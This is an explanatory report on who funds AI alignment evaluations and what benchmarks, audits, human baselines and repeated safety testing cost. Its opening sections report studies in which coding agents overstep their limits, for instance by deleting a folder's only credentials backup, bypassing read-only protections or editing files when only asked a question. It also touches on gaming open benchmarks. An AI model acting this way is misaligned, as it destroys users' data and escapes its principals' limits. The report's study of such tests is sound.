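# Who pays for open AI alignment benchmarks and continuous safety verification

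## What has to be paid for, and who could pay

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured test of what it can do or how it behaves. The companies that develop large AI models run many of these tests, usually around the release of a new model. Universities, non-profit organisations and government institutes run others. Regulators, business customers, insurers and ordinary users have reason to want the results, but most of them pay nothing towards the work.

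An alignment evaluation measures whether an AI system pursues the goals and respects the limits that people set for it, while other evaluations measure skill, for instance at mathematics or programming. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment as the effort to make AI systems "behave in line with human intentions and values". Skill and alignment can differ a good deal in the same system. *ScopeBench* (2026) contains 30 security-testing tasks that an agent can complete only by breaking the stated limits of the job. Each task has one version that includes the limits, to measure restraint, and one that omits them, to measure hacking ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points above Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ability and 35.6 points above it on restraint, so a buyer who had seen only the ability scores would have missed the larger difference.

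### One test from start to finish

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a programmer asks an AI agent, a model that can run commands and change files on a computer, to tidy up a folder. Of the five files in the folder, two are rubbish, two belong to the programmer's project, and one is an old-looking backup with the only copy of the credentials for a live database. An agent that stays within its permissions deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the backup.

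A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems. Somebody first has to write each task, including the request, the files, a check for whether the agent did the job, and further checks, which Qu and colleagues call traps, for unauthorised acts. To test each scenario, they ran three scripted behaviours through it (cautious, moderate and overeager). They kept it only if the cautious script set off fewer traps than the overeager one, since a scenario that catches every agent can't distinguish between them. They ended with 500 scenarios covering 24 types of overreach, and they traced every type to at least three outside sources, such as security catalogues and reported incidents.

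Even the wording of the request took experiments. In a pilot of 76 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 3.9% of runs when the request stated what the agent was allowed to touch, and in 15.8% when it did not. Stating the limits meant the agent didn't have to infer them. The effect was much weaker in a more varied set of scenarios, shrinking from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 for one other model. Without these experiments, a benchmark author could have published a reassuringly low rate that was mostly due to the phrasing.

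Running the test then requires a harness, which is software that gives tasks to a system, records what it does and scores it. Qu and colleagues' harness intercepts the agent's commands and compares the folder before and after. It also collects the agent's own event log, because agents can edit files in ways that the interception misses. A rollout is one complete attempt at one task. Anthropic's engineers call this a trial and run several per task because a model's output varies between attempts. Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 rollouts, each of which used computing time that somebody had to supply.

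The number grows because an agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the program that lets the model use tools and work through many steps, and the two have to be tested together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands, a scaffold that stops to ask before it continues, and in 27.7% inside Claude Code. A test in one scaffold is therefore weak evidence about the other, and a thorough tester has to pay for both.

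The runs then have to be graded. Qu and colleagues used fixed rules to check whether the backup still existed, since that is a plain fact. When a person regraded a sample of 50 runs, the rules had caught every violation the person found, but about a quarter of their alarms were false, all in one type of scenario. Other conduct is harder to reduce to a rule, so testers often use a second AI model as the judge. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, used a model to judge 900 tests of coding agents and had a person check 30 of the verdicts. On two of the three behaviours, the model's verdicts matched the person's in every case the person could decide. On the third, whether an agent changes files when its user has only asked a question, they matched in seven cases out of ten. The person had allowed edits to comments and notes, while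 the written rule counted every edit. Lim and Neo kept the rule, but another tester might just as reasonably have exempted those edits and reported a lower rate.

Human graders also disagree with each other. For *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked three computer-science students to decide whether an agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse in each of 156 short scenarios. In one pair, a user tells an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, and the agent proposes either to move a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, or to delete it permanently. All three students gave the same answer in 79 scenarios, about half. Using three graders costs more than using one, but the disagreement would not have been visible with a single grader.

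Someone still has to read the transcripts after grading, because automatic scores don't show when a pass or a fail is misleading. Lim and Neo designed one test to tempt agents with a colleague's login details, but when they read the transcripts, they found that in some runs the agent never came across the login. A judge scores such a run as clean, though the agent had no chance to show restraint. Anthropic's engineers describe the opposite mistake, in which a model failed a test as written because it had found a better solution for the user.

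The last thing to be paid for is the report. When a developer publishes one with a new model, describing its tests and safeguards, it is usually called a system card. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets out what any evaluation report should disclose: who did the testing, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. The paper scores 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2, judging only what each disclosed and not how good the testing was. The average was 1.25 for what was tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid. On that last point, 17 of the 20 reports gave no information, so readers could seldom find out who had paid for a test. Standards for such reports are still new. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked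 for comments on draft guidance in early 2026, and its notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

### Inside and outside testers

A developer runs a first-party evaluation on its own system, while another organisation runs a third-party evaluation, whoever pays for it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says outside assessors can confirm a developer's own tests, test its safety claims by different methods, or provide expertise or extra staff. An expert whom a developer hires to help with testing does third-party work in this sense, even if the expert checks none of the developer's claims.

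What researchers can test also depends on their access. Anyone who can buy ordinary use of a model can run a published benchmark on it. Lim and Neo worked this way, using commercial access to three models and a public collection of real coding sessions. Anthropic and OpenAI had monitored traffic inside their own companies and found real cases of agents overstepping their instructions, but Lim and Neo note that outside researchers cannot see those records.

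An audit needs that kind of access. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Their auditors would have access to far more than a paying customer does, including versions of a model with few safeguards, system logs, board minutes and staff. In the tidied folder example, a benchmark measures how often an agent deletes the backup in a staged setting. An auditor could ask how often it happened to real users last month, whether the company knew, and whether the safeguard described in the system card was switched on.

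Even repeating a developer's own test can require confidential material. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessors may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, including the exact prompts, and that they often find these hard to obtain.

### What "open" can mean

An open benchmark may have open tasks, open software, open results, or any combination of these. Open tasks let outsiders judge whether the questions are fair. Open software lets them run the test on systems the benchmark's authors never tried, if they can pay for the computing. Open results let readers compare systems without running anything, and if the full records are public, readers can also regrade old runs by a new rule. Pochampally released the scenarios, human labels, prompts and simulated tools. *ScopeBench* comes with its tasks and code, a public leaderboard and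 a way for outsiders to contribute tasks. Qu and colleagues have promised to release their tasks, software and run records on publication.

Because anyone can read the tasks in an open benchmark, a developer can train a system on them, on purpose or by accident, and the system's score may then mean little. Pochampally demonstrated how little by looking at the benchmark and then writing a three-line rule that picks an answer from keywords. The rule agreed with the human labels on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten AI models in the study. Yet it changed its answer in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in one important feature, such as whether the user could undo the action.

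The usual defence is a held-out set, a group of test items that the tester keeps secret so that nobody can train a system on them. NIST launched such a government programme in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a trade-press report. The programme starts with models that process images and text, not with alignment. Secrecy creates other expenses, because someone has to guard the items, run the tests for everyone and write new items when the old ones leak. Outsiders also have to trust test items they cannot read.

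### Why a result expires

A finding applies to one version of a model, inside one scaffold, with one set of safeguards and instructions, and small changes can overturn it. In another of Lim and Neo's tests, a coding agent encountered a file that its user's system had marked as read-only. Three models bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 runs out of 100. Lim and Neo then added a rule forbidding this to the project's written instructions and changed nothing else. Two of the models stopped entirely. The third, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, still did it in 13 runs out of 100. The first result would therefore have greatly overstated how often these models would bypass the protection at a company that already had such a rule.

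Developers keep changing the model, the software around it and its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors examine slow-moving matters such as governance at intervals, return after a major release or a serious incident, and leave automated checks running on the parts that change fastest. Staufer and colleagues propose that each report list what would make it obsolete, such as substantial further training or a new setting of use. Continuous verification means repeating checks as models, safeguards and uses change, instead of checking once before release. A one-off grant can pay for writing a benchmark, but repeated checking needs an income for as long as people use the system.

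### Who could pay, and in what form

Evaluators need money for staff, computing power to run the models, and access to systems and records. Computing power can run short for mundane reasons. Lim and Neo had to run one part of their comparison through a different provider because of a problem with usage credits.

Developers can supply all of these, and confidential access has to come from them. Foundations can give money and buy computing, but they cannot give access to a developer's files. Governments can also give money and buy computing, and they can use law or purchasing power to obtain access. Brundage and colleagues want public buyers to require audits of the AI systems they procure. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that organisations that assess AI systems were funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers.

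Investors, business customers and insurers also have a stake in the results. Investors want to know what risks they are taking on, and could require an outside audit before they invest. Business customers could require one when they sign a contract. When NIST (2026) invited comments in August on another draft about evaluations, it named business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. But a public report helps every customer, including those who paid nothing, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else to commission it. Insurers have a more direct motive, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Some, however, have excluded AI harms from their policies, and an insurer that covers none of the damage has little reason to pay for testing.

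Brundage and colleagues also mention funds run by a regulator and levies on the whole industry. They do not recommend a particular funding model, because they found little evidence on how well the alternatives work when someone other than the inspected company pays.

Choosing who should pay is hard because evaluators also need access to the model, which the developer can withdraw. Most evaluations that depend on this access take place under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator may publish. An evaluator who hopes to see the next model has a reason to soften a bad finding about this one. Any way of paying for evaluations therefore has to produce enough testing and leave the tester free to report bad news. A developer's budget may fund plenty of testing without giving the tester that freedom. A foundation's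 grant can leave the tester free to publish anything, but with only an outside view of the system.

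## What it costs to run an evaluation

An evaluator can estimate the bill for a test before running it. The bill is the number of rollouts times the cost of one rollout:

cost = tasks × repeats × configurations × (model usage + computing for the test environment + grading)

A configuration is one combination of a model, a scaffold and settings, such as how long the model may reason before it acts. Repeats are the number of times each configuration attempts the same task. A test with 100 tasks, five repeats and ten configurations needs 5,000 rollouts, so each extra cent per rollout adds $50. The formula covers the cost of running an existing test, but not staff pay or the cost of writing tasks.

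Model usage is usually the largest item in the brackets. Companies charge for it by the token, a unit of text that is often shorter than a word, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. In September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. Agents often use hundreds of thousands of tokens in one rollout. A rollout that reads 500,000 tokens and writes 20,000 would cost $9 with Claude Opus 4.1 and about $0.06 with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

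### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The fullest public accounts of evaluation costs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports running 21,730 rollouts over 9 models and 9 benchmarks for about $40,000, or about $1.84 each. The benchmarks cover coding, web browsing, science and customer service. None of them is an alignment evaluation, but an alignment test of an agent uses the same kind of rollout, so these prices apply to it too.

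Costs vary widely around the average. One run of ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while one of Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on live websites, cost over $450. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports from HAL's records that the cost per task on a set of 50 software repairs ranged from 8 cents to $32, depending on the model and scaffold. The median costs of running one agent on seven of the benchmarks add up to about $790.

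Ndzomga describes these costs as usage fees. Kapoor and colleagues also spread the work over hundreds of rented virtual machines, which cut the running time from weeks to hours, and the $1.84 probably excludes most of the cost of renting them. Ndzomga, who is one of HAL's authors, gives a total of $46,000 for 242 runs. This total comes from the same accounts as HAL's figure, after the HAL team had added more runs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs on the Hugging Face website, wrongly treats it as an independent reproduction.

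HAL mostly ran each configuration once per task. Running each one eight times would raise the bill to about $320,000, but a company needs repeated runs to judge whether an agent is dependable. On one customer-service benchmark cited in the survey, an agent's score can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed in all eight.

The formula also leaves out the cost of runs that an evaluator pays for but can't use. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard a set of paid runs with one scaffold after they discovered that its instructions contained examples from the benchmark. On three of the benchmarks, agents ran into obstacles such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Some providers replaced the model behind a name without telling anyone, so two halves of an experiment could test different systems.

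### PaperBench and the cost of grading

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch by writing the code and running the experiments. The paper estimates that a 12-hour run with OpenAI's o1 model cost $400 in usage fees per paper, or $8,000 for all 20.

Grading cost another $66 per paper, or $1,320 for all 20. The papers have 8,316 criteria in total. An AI judge assesses each criterion separately and is given the paper and the full marking scheme each time, so it reads about 50 million tokens per paper. The agents also need a graphics processor (GPU) for 12 hours per paper, which Starace and colleagues did not price. At the survey's rate of $1.50 an hour, that adds $360. The total is a little under $9,700, compared with the survey's figure of about $9,500. Model usage makes up more than four fifths of the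 total.

The split between rollout and grading costs depends heavily on the judge. With o1 as the judge, grading would have cost $830 per paper, or $16,600 in all, twice as much as the rollouts. Starace and colleagues compared several judges with human graders on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random guessing gets 0.49. The o1 judge scored 0.84, the $66 judge scored 0.83, and an $8 judge scored 0.59. The researchers could choose between them only because they had first paid people to grade a sample, which took an expert tens of hours per paper.

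Starace and colleagues made three attempts at each paper in their main experiment, which would cost about $28,500 for one model by the survey's figure. For groups with less money, they released a smaller version that costs about $4,200 and checks the agent's code without running it. Scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so the cheaper version is a poor substitute for the full one.

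A low budget can also be part of a benchmark's design. *ResearchGym* (2026), another test of AI research skills, costs a little over $300 in usage fees and about $360 in GPU time to run from start to finish. According to the survey, its rules limit each task to $10 of model usage and 24 hours on one GPU.

### Paying more for the same score

Configurations differ far more in price than in results. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold completed 42% of tasks for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold completed 40% for $1,577. Both the model and the scaffold changed, so the ninefold difference can't be attributed to the scaffold alone. The survey also cites a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks from Exgentic, a $22,000 study. It attributes that spread to scaffolds, but *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) notes that Exgentic compared five models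 as well as five agent designs, so scaffolds alone can't account for that spread either.

*GameLogicBench* (September 2026) tested 20 pairings of a model with a scaffold on programming video games. Pairings that solved the same share of tasks differed in cost by a factor of up to 25. Qwen-3.8-Max solved between 26% and 44% of the tasks, depending on which of three scaffolds it ran in.

More expensive runs sometimes score lower. Princeton University's *HAL* website lists a $625 run on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, that solved 7.7%, and a $1.74 run that solved 9.2%. SciCode has 65 problems, so the runs solved five and six respectively, and a difference of one problem could easily be luck. The gap of seven tasks in 300 on Online Mind2Web could also be luck. The safer reading is that the extra money bought no measurable improvement. In 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues,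 longer reasoning also left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

Someone who wants a capable agent at a low price can use these results to choose a configuration. An alignment tester has less choice, because they want to learn how an agent behaves in the scaffold people actually use. Qu and colleagues found that the same model can overstep far more often in one scaffold than in another, so a tester who ran only the cheaper one could miss the problem.

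### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Older benchmarks consist of thousands of short-answer questions, and researchers found that they could leave out most of them because the questions overlap a great deal in what they reveal about a model. Running HELM, a 2022 Stanford University benchmark, on 30 models cost roughly $100,000 in fees and computing. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes a way to cut that computing by up to 200 times while keeping the ranking of the models almost the same. Every model answers a small number of questions, which is enough to place the weak ones, and only the models near the top answer more. Another team reduced a 14,000-question test to 100 questions with an error of about 2%.

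Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks that can be cut. Many contain only 50 to 300, and each requires a long, multi-step rollout. An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, so a subset of tasks that ranks today's agents correctly may misrank agents built differently.

Ndzomga used past results from eight agent benchmarks to look for a reliable way to select tasks. The best rule was to keep only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed. If a share *p* of agents pass a task, the information it gives about their relative ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is greatest when half of them pass and zero when all pass or all fail, since the task then doesn't distinguish between them.

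The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which makes a test 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper. The survey rounds this to between 2 and 3.5 times. The reduced tests still ranked agents well. When Ndzomga predicted the results of agents whose scaffold had played no part in the selection, the best methods put 90% of pairs in the right order. The actual scores were harder to predict. A reduced test could explain 90% of the variation in scores in the easiest setting, but only 65% with an unfamiliar scaffold. Somebody also has to run five to ten agents through the full benchmark before the rule can be used. The rule fails on SciCode because only four of the 65 problems fall in the middle range.

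The rule has a more basic drawback for alignment, because it selects tasks that help rank agents. Ndzomga advises against it when the tester needs an absolute figure. A customer about to give an agent access to company files needs to know how often it will do something it shouldn't. The rule would also throw out the most relevant tasks. If agents behave properly on a task in 999 runs out of 1,000, *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for a task that half of them fail. The first task is nearly useless for ranking agents, but it may be the only one in the benchmark that provokes the dangerous behaviour.

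### How many runs a rare failure needs

Suppose an agent misbehaves with probability *p* in each run. The chance that it never misbehaves in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough runs without misbehavior to bring that chance down to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* very close to 3/*p*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, or one in 1,000 runs, the tester needs about 3,000 runs without misbehavior.

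The table shows what this would cost for one configuration, first at HAL's average cost per run and then at $10 per run. The 500,000-token rollout described above would cost roughly $10 with Claude Opus 4.1.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at $1.84 a run | Cost at $10 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $552 | $3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $5,520 | $30,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $55,200 | $300,000 |

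Ruling out a 0.1% failure rate for nine models would cost about $50,000 at the lower price, more than HAL spent on all nine of its benchmarks. That assumes the minimum of 3,000 runs per model, with no failures. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,750 in total to support the same claim. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, so even a fairly safe agent will often need the longer test.

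The calculation depends on the runs being independent, and repeats of the same task usually aren't. The research organisation Epoch AI runs a benchmark of 68 mathematics problems that were all unsolved in August 2026. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) includes the results of repeated attempts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. It failed in all 172 attempts on 63 other problems. The outcome depended mostly on the problem, so running the same one again added little information.

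If misbehaviour clusters in the same way, 100 repeats of 30 scenarios provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent runs. In the extreme case, where a scenario either always makes the agent misbehave or never does, the tester has made only 30 observations, and a clean result only rules out misbehaviour in more than about 10% of similar scenarios. In less extreme cases, statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of repeats per scenario and *r* is the correlation between them. With 100 repeats and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs count as about 275, and a clean result rules out only failure rates above about 1.1%, instead of 0.1%. A tester who has seen no failures cannot estimate *r* from the results, because they contain no variation. The remedy is to write more scenarios, which takes staff time as well as computing.

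Imperfect tests require even more runs. If the grader catches only three out of four violations, the tester needs 4,000 runs to support the claim. Runs in which the agent never encounters the temptation, like some of Lim and Neo's, don't count. Even 3,000 good runs cover only the kinds of situation that the test's designers thought of.

### Cheaper models, dearer tests

The price of running a benchmark at a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). The paper combined records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks with the prices at the time. The estimate is weakest for the software benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where the data are too thin to rule out no fall at all.

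Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model scored best rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Newer models are larger and reason at greater length, so they use many more tokens. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, if the price of computing falls by a factor of 10 but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, the best score costs 10 times as much to achieve. Across all the models in their data, the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly flat, though for some models it reached thousands of dollars.

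These trends affect different items in the formula. Grading should get cheaper as existing levels of skill get cheaper, because a judge only has to be good enough for its task. Retesting a product that still runs on last year's model should get cheaper too. Rollouts for testing a new model follow the rising trend, because the tester can't substitute a cheaper model.

By 2026, cheap and expensive evaluations had moved far apart in cost. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026), an August study of agents that answer questions about software, used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive older model. One of its experimental conditions cost about 10 cents a question and $74 in total. Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark gives each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247, and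 ran out of budget on the rest, so its run cost about $20,000. Four other models solved none, and if they also used the full $300 on every problem, the five runs together cost about $100,000.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. The total cost rose to over $220,000, or more than $1,100 per attempt on average, and the number of problems solved rose from two to five. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so none of them would have counted in the official run. A spending limit keeps the cost predictable, but the score then measures only what the model can do within that budget. This is a serious limitation for a safety test, since an attacker or a large customer may spend more than the tester did.

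These are list prices. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the page with the benchmark's current results, explains that the $300 limit is counted at each model's standard rate, so an evaluator with donated or discounted access may pay less. Difficult mathematics is an extreme case, and most alignment tests need much shorter runs. But if agents are tested on jobs that take them many hours, the price per run will rise toward this level. At $300 a run, the 3,000 clean runs would cost $900,000.

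### Who can still afford to test

The Hugging Face survey argues that lack of money now limits universities, public AI safety institutes and journalists before lack of technical ability does, and that many evaluators are "already priced out". Gundlach and colleagues likewise call the cost of long agent tests prohibitive for academic groups. Both base their claims on prices, and neither counts the groups that gave up on a test because of its cost.

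Some evidence suggests that universities, independent researchers and public institutes can still do this work despite the cost. HAL is a university project, although it relied on grants and donated usage credits. *ResearchGym* costs less than $700 to run, and many research groups could afford $5,520 for 3,000 short rollouts. Ndzomga, who has no institutional affiliation, did useful work by analysing results that others had already published. According to the survey itself, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has run agents for millions of steps to study the effect of extra computing.

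Cost limits what these groups can find out. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1, one of the most expensive models of the time, out of Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. They ran most configurations once, and have since stopped adding new models while they work on measuring reliability. Comparing six models on PaperBench with three attempts each would cost more than $150,000 by the survey's estimate. A university can still rank agents or show that some failure happens fairly often, but it will struggle to show that a failure is rare in the newest and most expensive models, which is what a company or regulator would most want to know before relying on them.

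Usage limits, as well as cost, can prevent an evaluation. Starace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their experiments but had to leave it out because Anthropic's limits on how fast customers could use the model kept them from finishing.

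## What it costs to build tests and repeat them for each new model

Besides computing, an evaluator has to pay people to write the tasks, attempt them, check them for faults and read the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes a benchmark of eight tasks that measure how well a model plans machine-learning experiments. Each task took about 30 hours to design and build. Jaffe and Sherburn also reviewed trial runs by AI agents, tried to break each task by hand and with AI, and had a person attempt it.

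A score on such a task means little without a skilled person's score for comparison, so evaluators also pay people to do the task, which gives them a human baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, with at least two per task. Each human attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly for pay at $119 an hour. An attempt by the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, cost $282.

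If each researcher made one attempt, the human baselines cost about $219,000, and building the tasks would add about $29,000 at the same hourly rate. Testing Claude Opus 5.5, which made six attempts at each of seven tasks, cost about $12,000. Preparing the benchmark therefore cost about 20 times as much as testing one model.

Saving money on the baseline can distort the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that people who lack time, tools or motivation will score too low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. It asks evaluators to report how long people had and what resources they could use. Jaffe and Sherburn paid their researchers to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the subject before they started.

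Many alignment evaluations do not need to compare a model with a skilled worker, but they still need people to decide what counts as overstepping, as Pochampally's three students did.

### How METR timed people

METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures what AI agents can do without help and publishes the results on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the agent takes. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security.

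The measure requires an estimate of how long each task takes a person. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR generally gave these people the same instructions and tools as the agents and asked them to work as fast as they could. It then took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which reduces the influence of a few very slow attempts.

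METR's advertisement for this work, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. At those rates, 2,529 hours would cost between about $250,000 and $630,000. Much of that time produced no usable measurement, because only 286 of the 558 attempts at tasks longer than the very shortest ones succeeded.

Measured time horizons also depend on whose work is timed. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some problems from their own organisation's software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. A two-hour task in this suite therefore means two hours of work for a competent newcomer. An evaluator who timed maintainers would report much shorter horizons for the same agents.

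METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, people typically made about four attempts per task, but 29% of the tasks rely on an expert's estimate because the measured times were missing or unusable. Measured times are much rarer for long tasks. METR had them for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the suite but excludes all tasks with estimated lengths and the very shortest tasks, which leaves 96.

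Contractors' wages don't explain this gap. Four attempts at an eight-hour task cost $3,200 at the basic rate, so timing people on the other 26 long tasks would have cost about $83,000, or somewhat more because some take longer than eight hours. The harder part is probably finding people who can finish the tasks, since Nguyen and Fithian give too few successful attempts as one reason for using an expert's figure.

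Even when measured well, the time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI agent. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI models and found that, among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

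### What longer tasks would cost

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The cost of a human baseline rises in proportion to the length of the task. At the advertised rates, four attempts at a 40-hour task cost between $16,000 and $40,000. Four attempts at a task that takes a working month, or 167 hours, cost between about $67,000 and $167,000, and a set of thirty such tasks costs $2 million to $5 million. If half the attempts failed, as they did on the earlier tasks, getting four successful attempts per task would cost about twice as much. These sums don't include writing the tasks. Developers may also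 release new models during the month it takes someone to attempt one of the longer tasks.

In early 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy invited proposals for tests of this kind, which would challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. It expected to give between $200,000 and $5 million per project, over six months to two years. At the higher pay rate, thirty month-long baselines would use up its largest grant.

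A cheaper approach is to choose long tasks that a computer can check. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June found that current agents could complete some of these tasks, which would take people weeks. But it also found that agents did best where progress was easy to check and were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. A suite of easily checked tasks would therefore overstate what agents can do on other tasks.

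### Staff who run the tests and read the records

To test a new model, METR first sets up access, chooses a scaffold and tries the model on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in the main set, for about 1,000 runs in all. These runs could in theory take a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people have to review any run that looks like cheating. METR researchers "read lots of agent transcripts", according to one of its job advertisements reposted on a careers site.

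The people who can do this work could also work for AI developers, and their pay reflects that. METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". In 2026 it advertised $250,000 to $450,000 a year for research staff, and more for exceptional candidates. An older advertisement, still online in April 2025, offered METR researchers $158,000 to $276,000. The midpoint of the range rose about 60%, though the two advertisements may not describe equally senior jobs.

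Staffing appears to limit METR's output more than computing does. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free model usage, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Yet METR cites limited capacity as a reason for skipping some releases, and in May 2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Early that year, it told supporters it was "investing heavily in hiring".

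### How benchmarks wear out

An evaluator has to pay for new tests when the old ones stop being informative. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, corrected it in June 2026 and declared it saturated in September 2026, 14 months after launch. Open Philanthropy noted that the best models solved less than 2% of the wider FrontierMath collection at its release, and that OpenAI's o3 had reached 25% by early 2025. OpenAI ran the o3 test itself, with far more computing power and access to the benchmark.

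A benchmark that costs $250,000 to prepare and lasts 14 months costs about $214,000 a year to replace. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to make their benchmark last longer by choosing tasks where the best possible score is far above what an expert achieves. Claude Opus 5.5 has already passed the experts, reaching the same scores with less than half the computing time. The tasks can still rank better models, but the human baselines, the most expensive part of the benchmark, are becoming less useful. Jaffe and Sherburn now compare the newest models with an earlier AI model instead.

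Faulty items also shorten a benchmark's life. When METR enlarged its suite, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed 53 others, 40% in total, typically because the description was confusing, the scoring had an error or there was an easy way to cheat. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of one customer-service benchmark. Checking also has to continue after publication. OpenAI has audited two widely used programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 eleven months after its launch.

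Errors in a benchmark's answer key distort the scores of the most capable models most. If 10% of the answers are wrong, a model that solves 30% of the problems loses a few points. A model that solves every problem scores 90%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that it still fails on the hardest tenth.

Repairing a test suite creates further work, because old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. After METR changed its suite, it raised its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. It recalculated horizons for only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others could not be retested because they were no longer publicly available.

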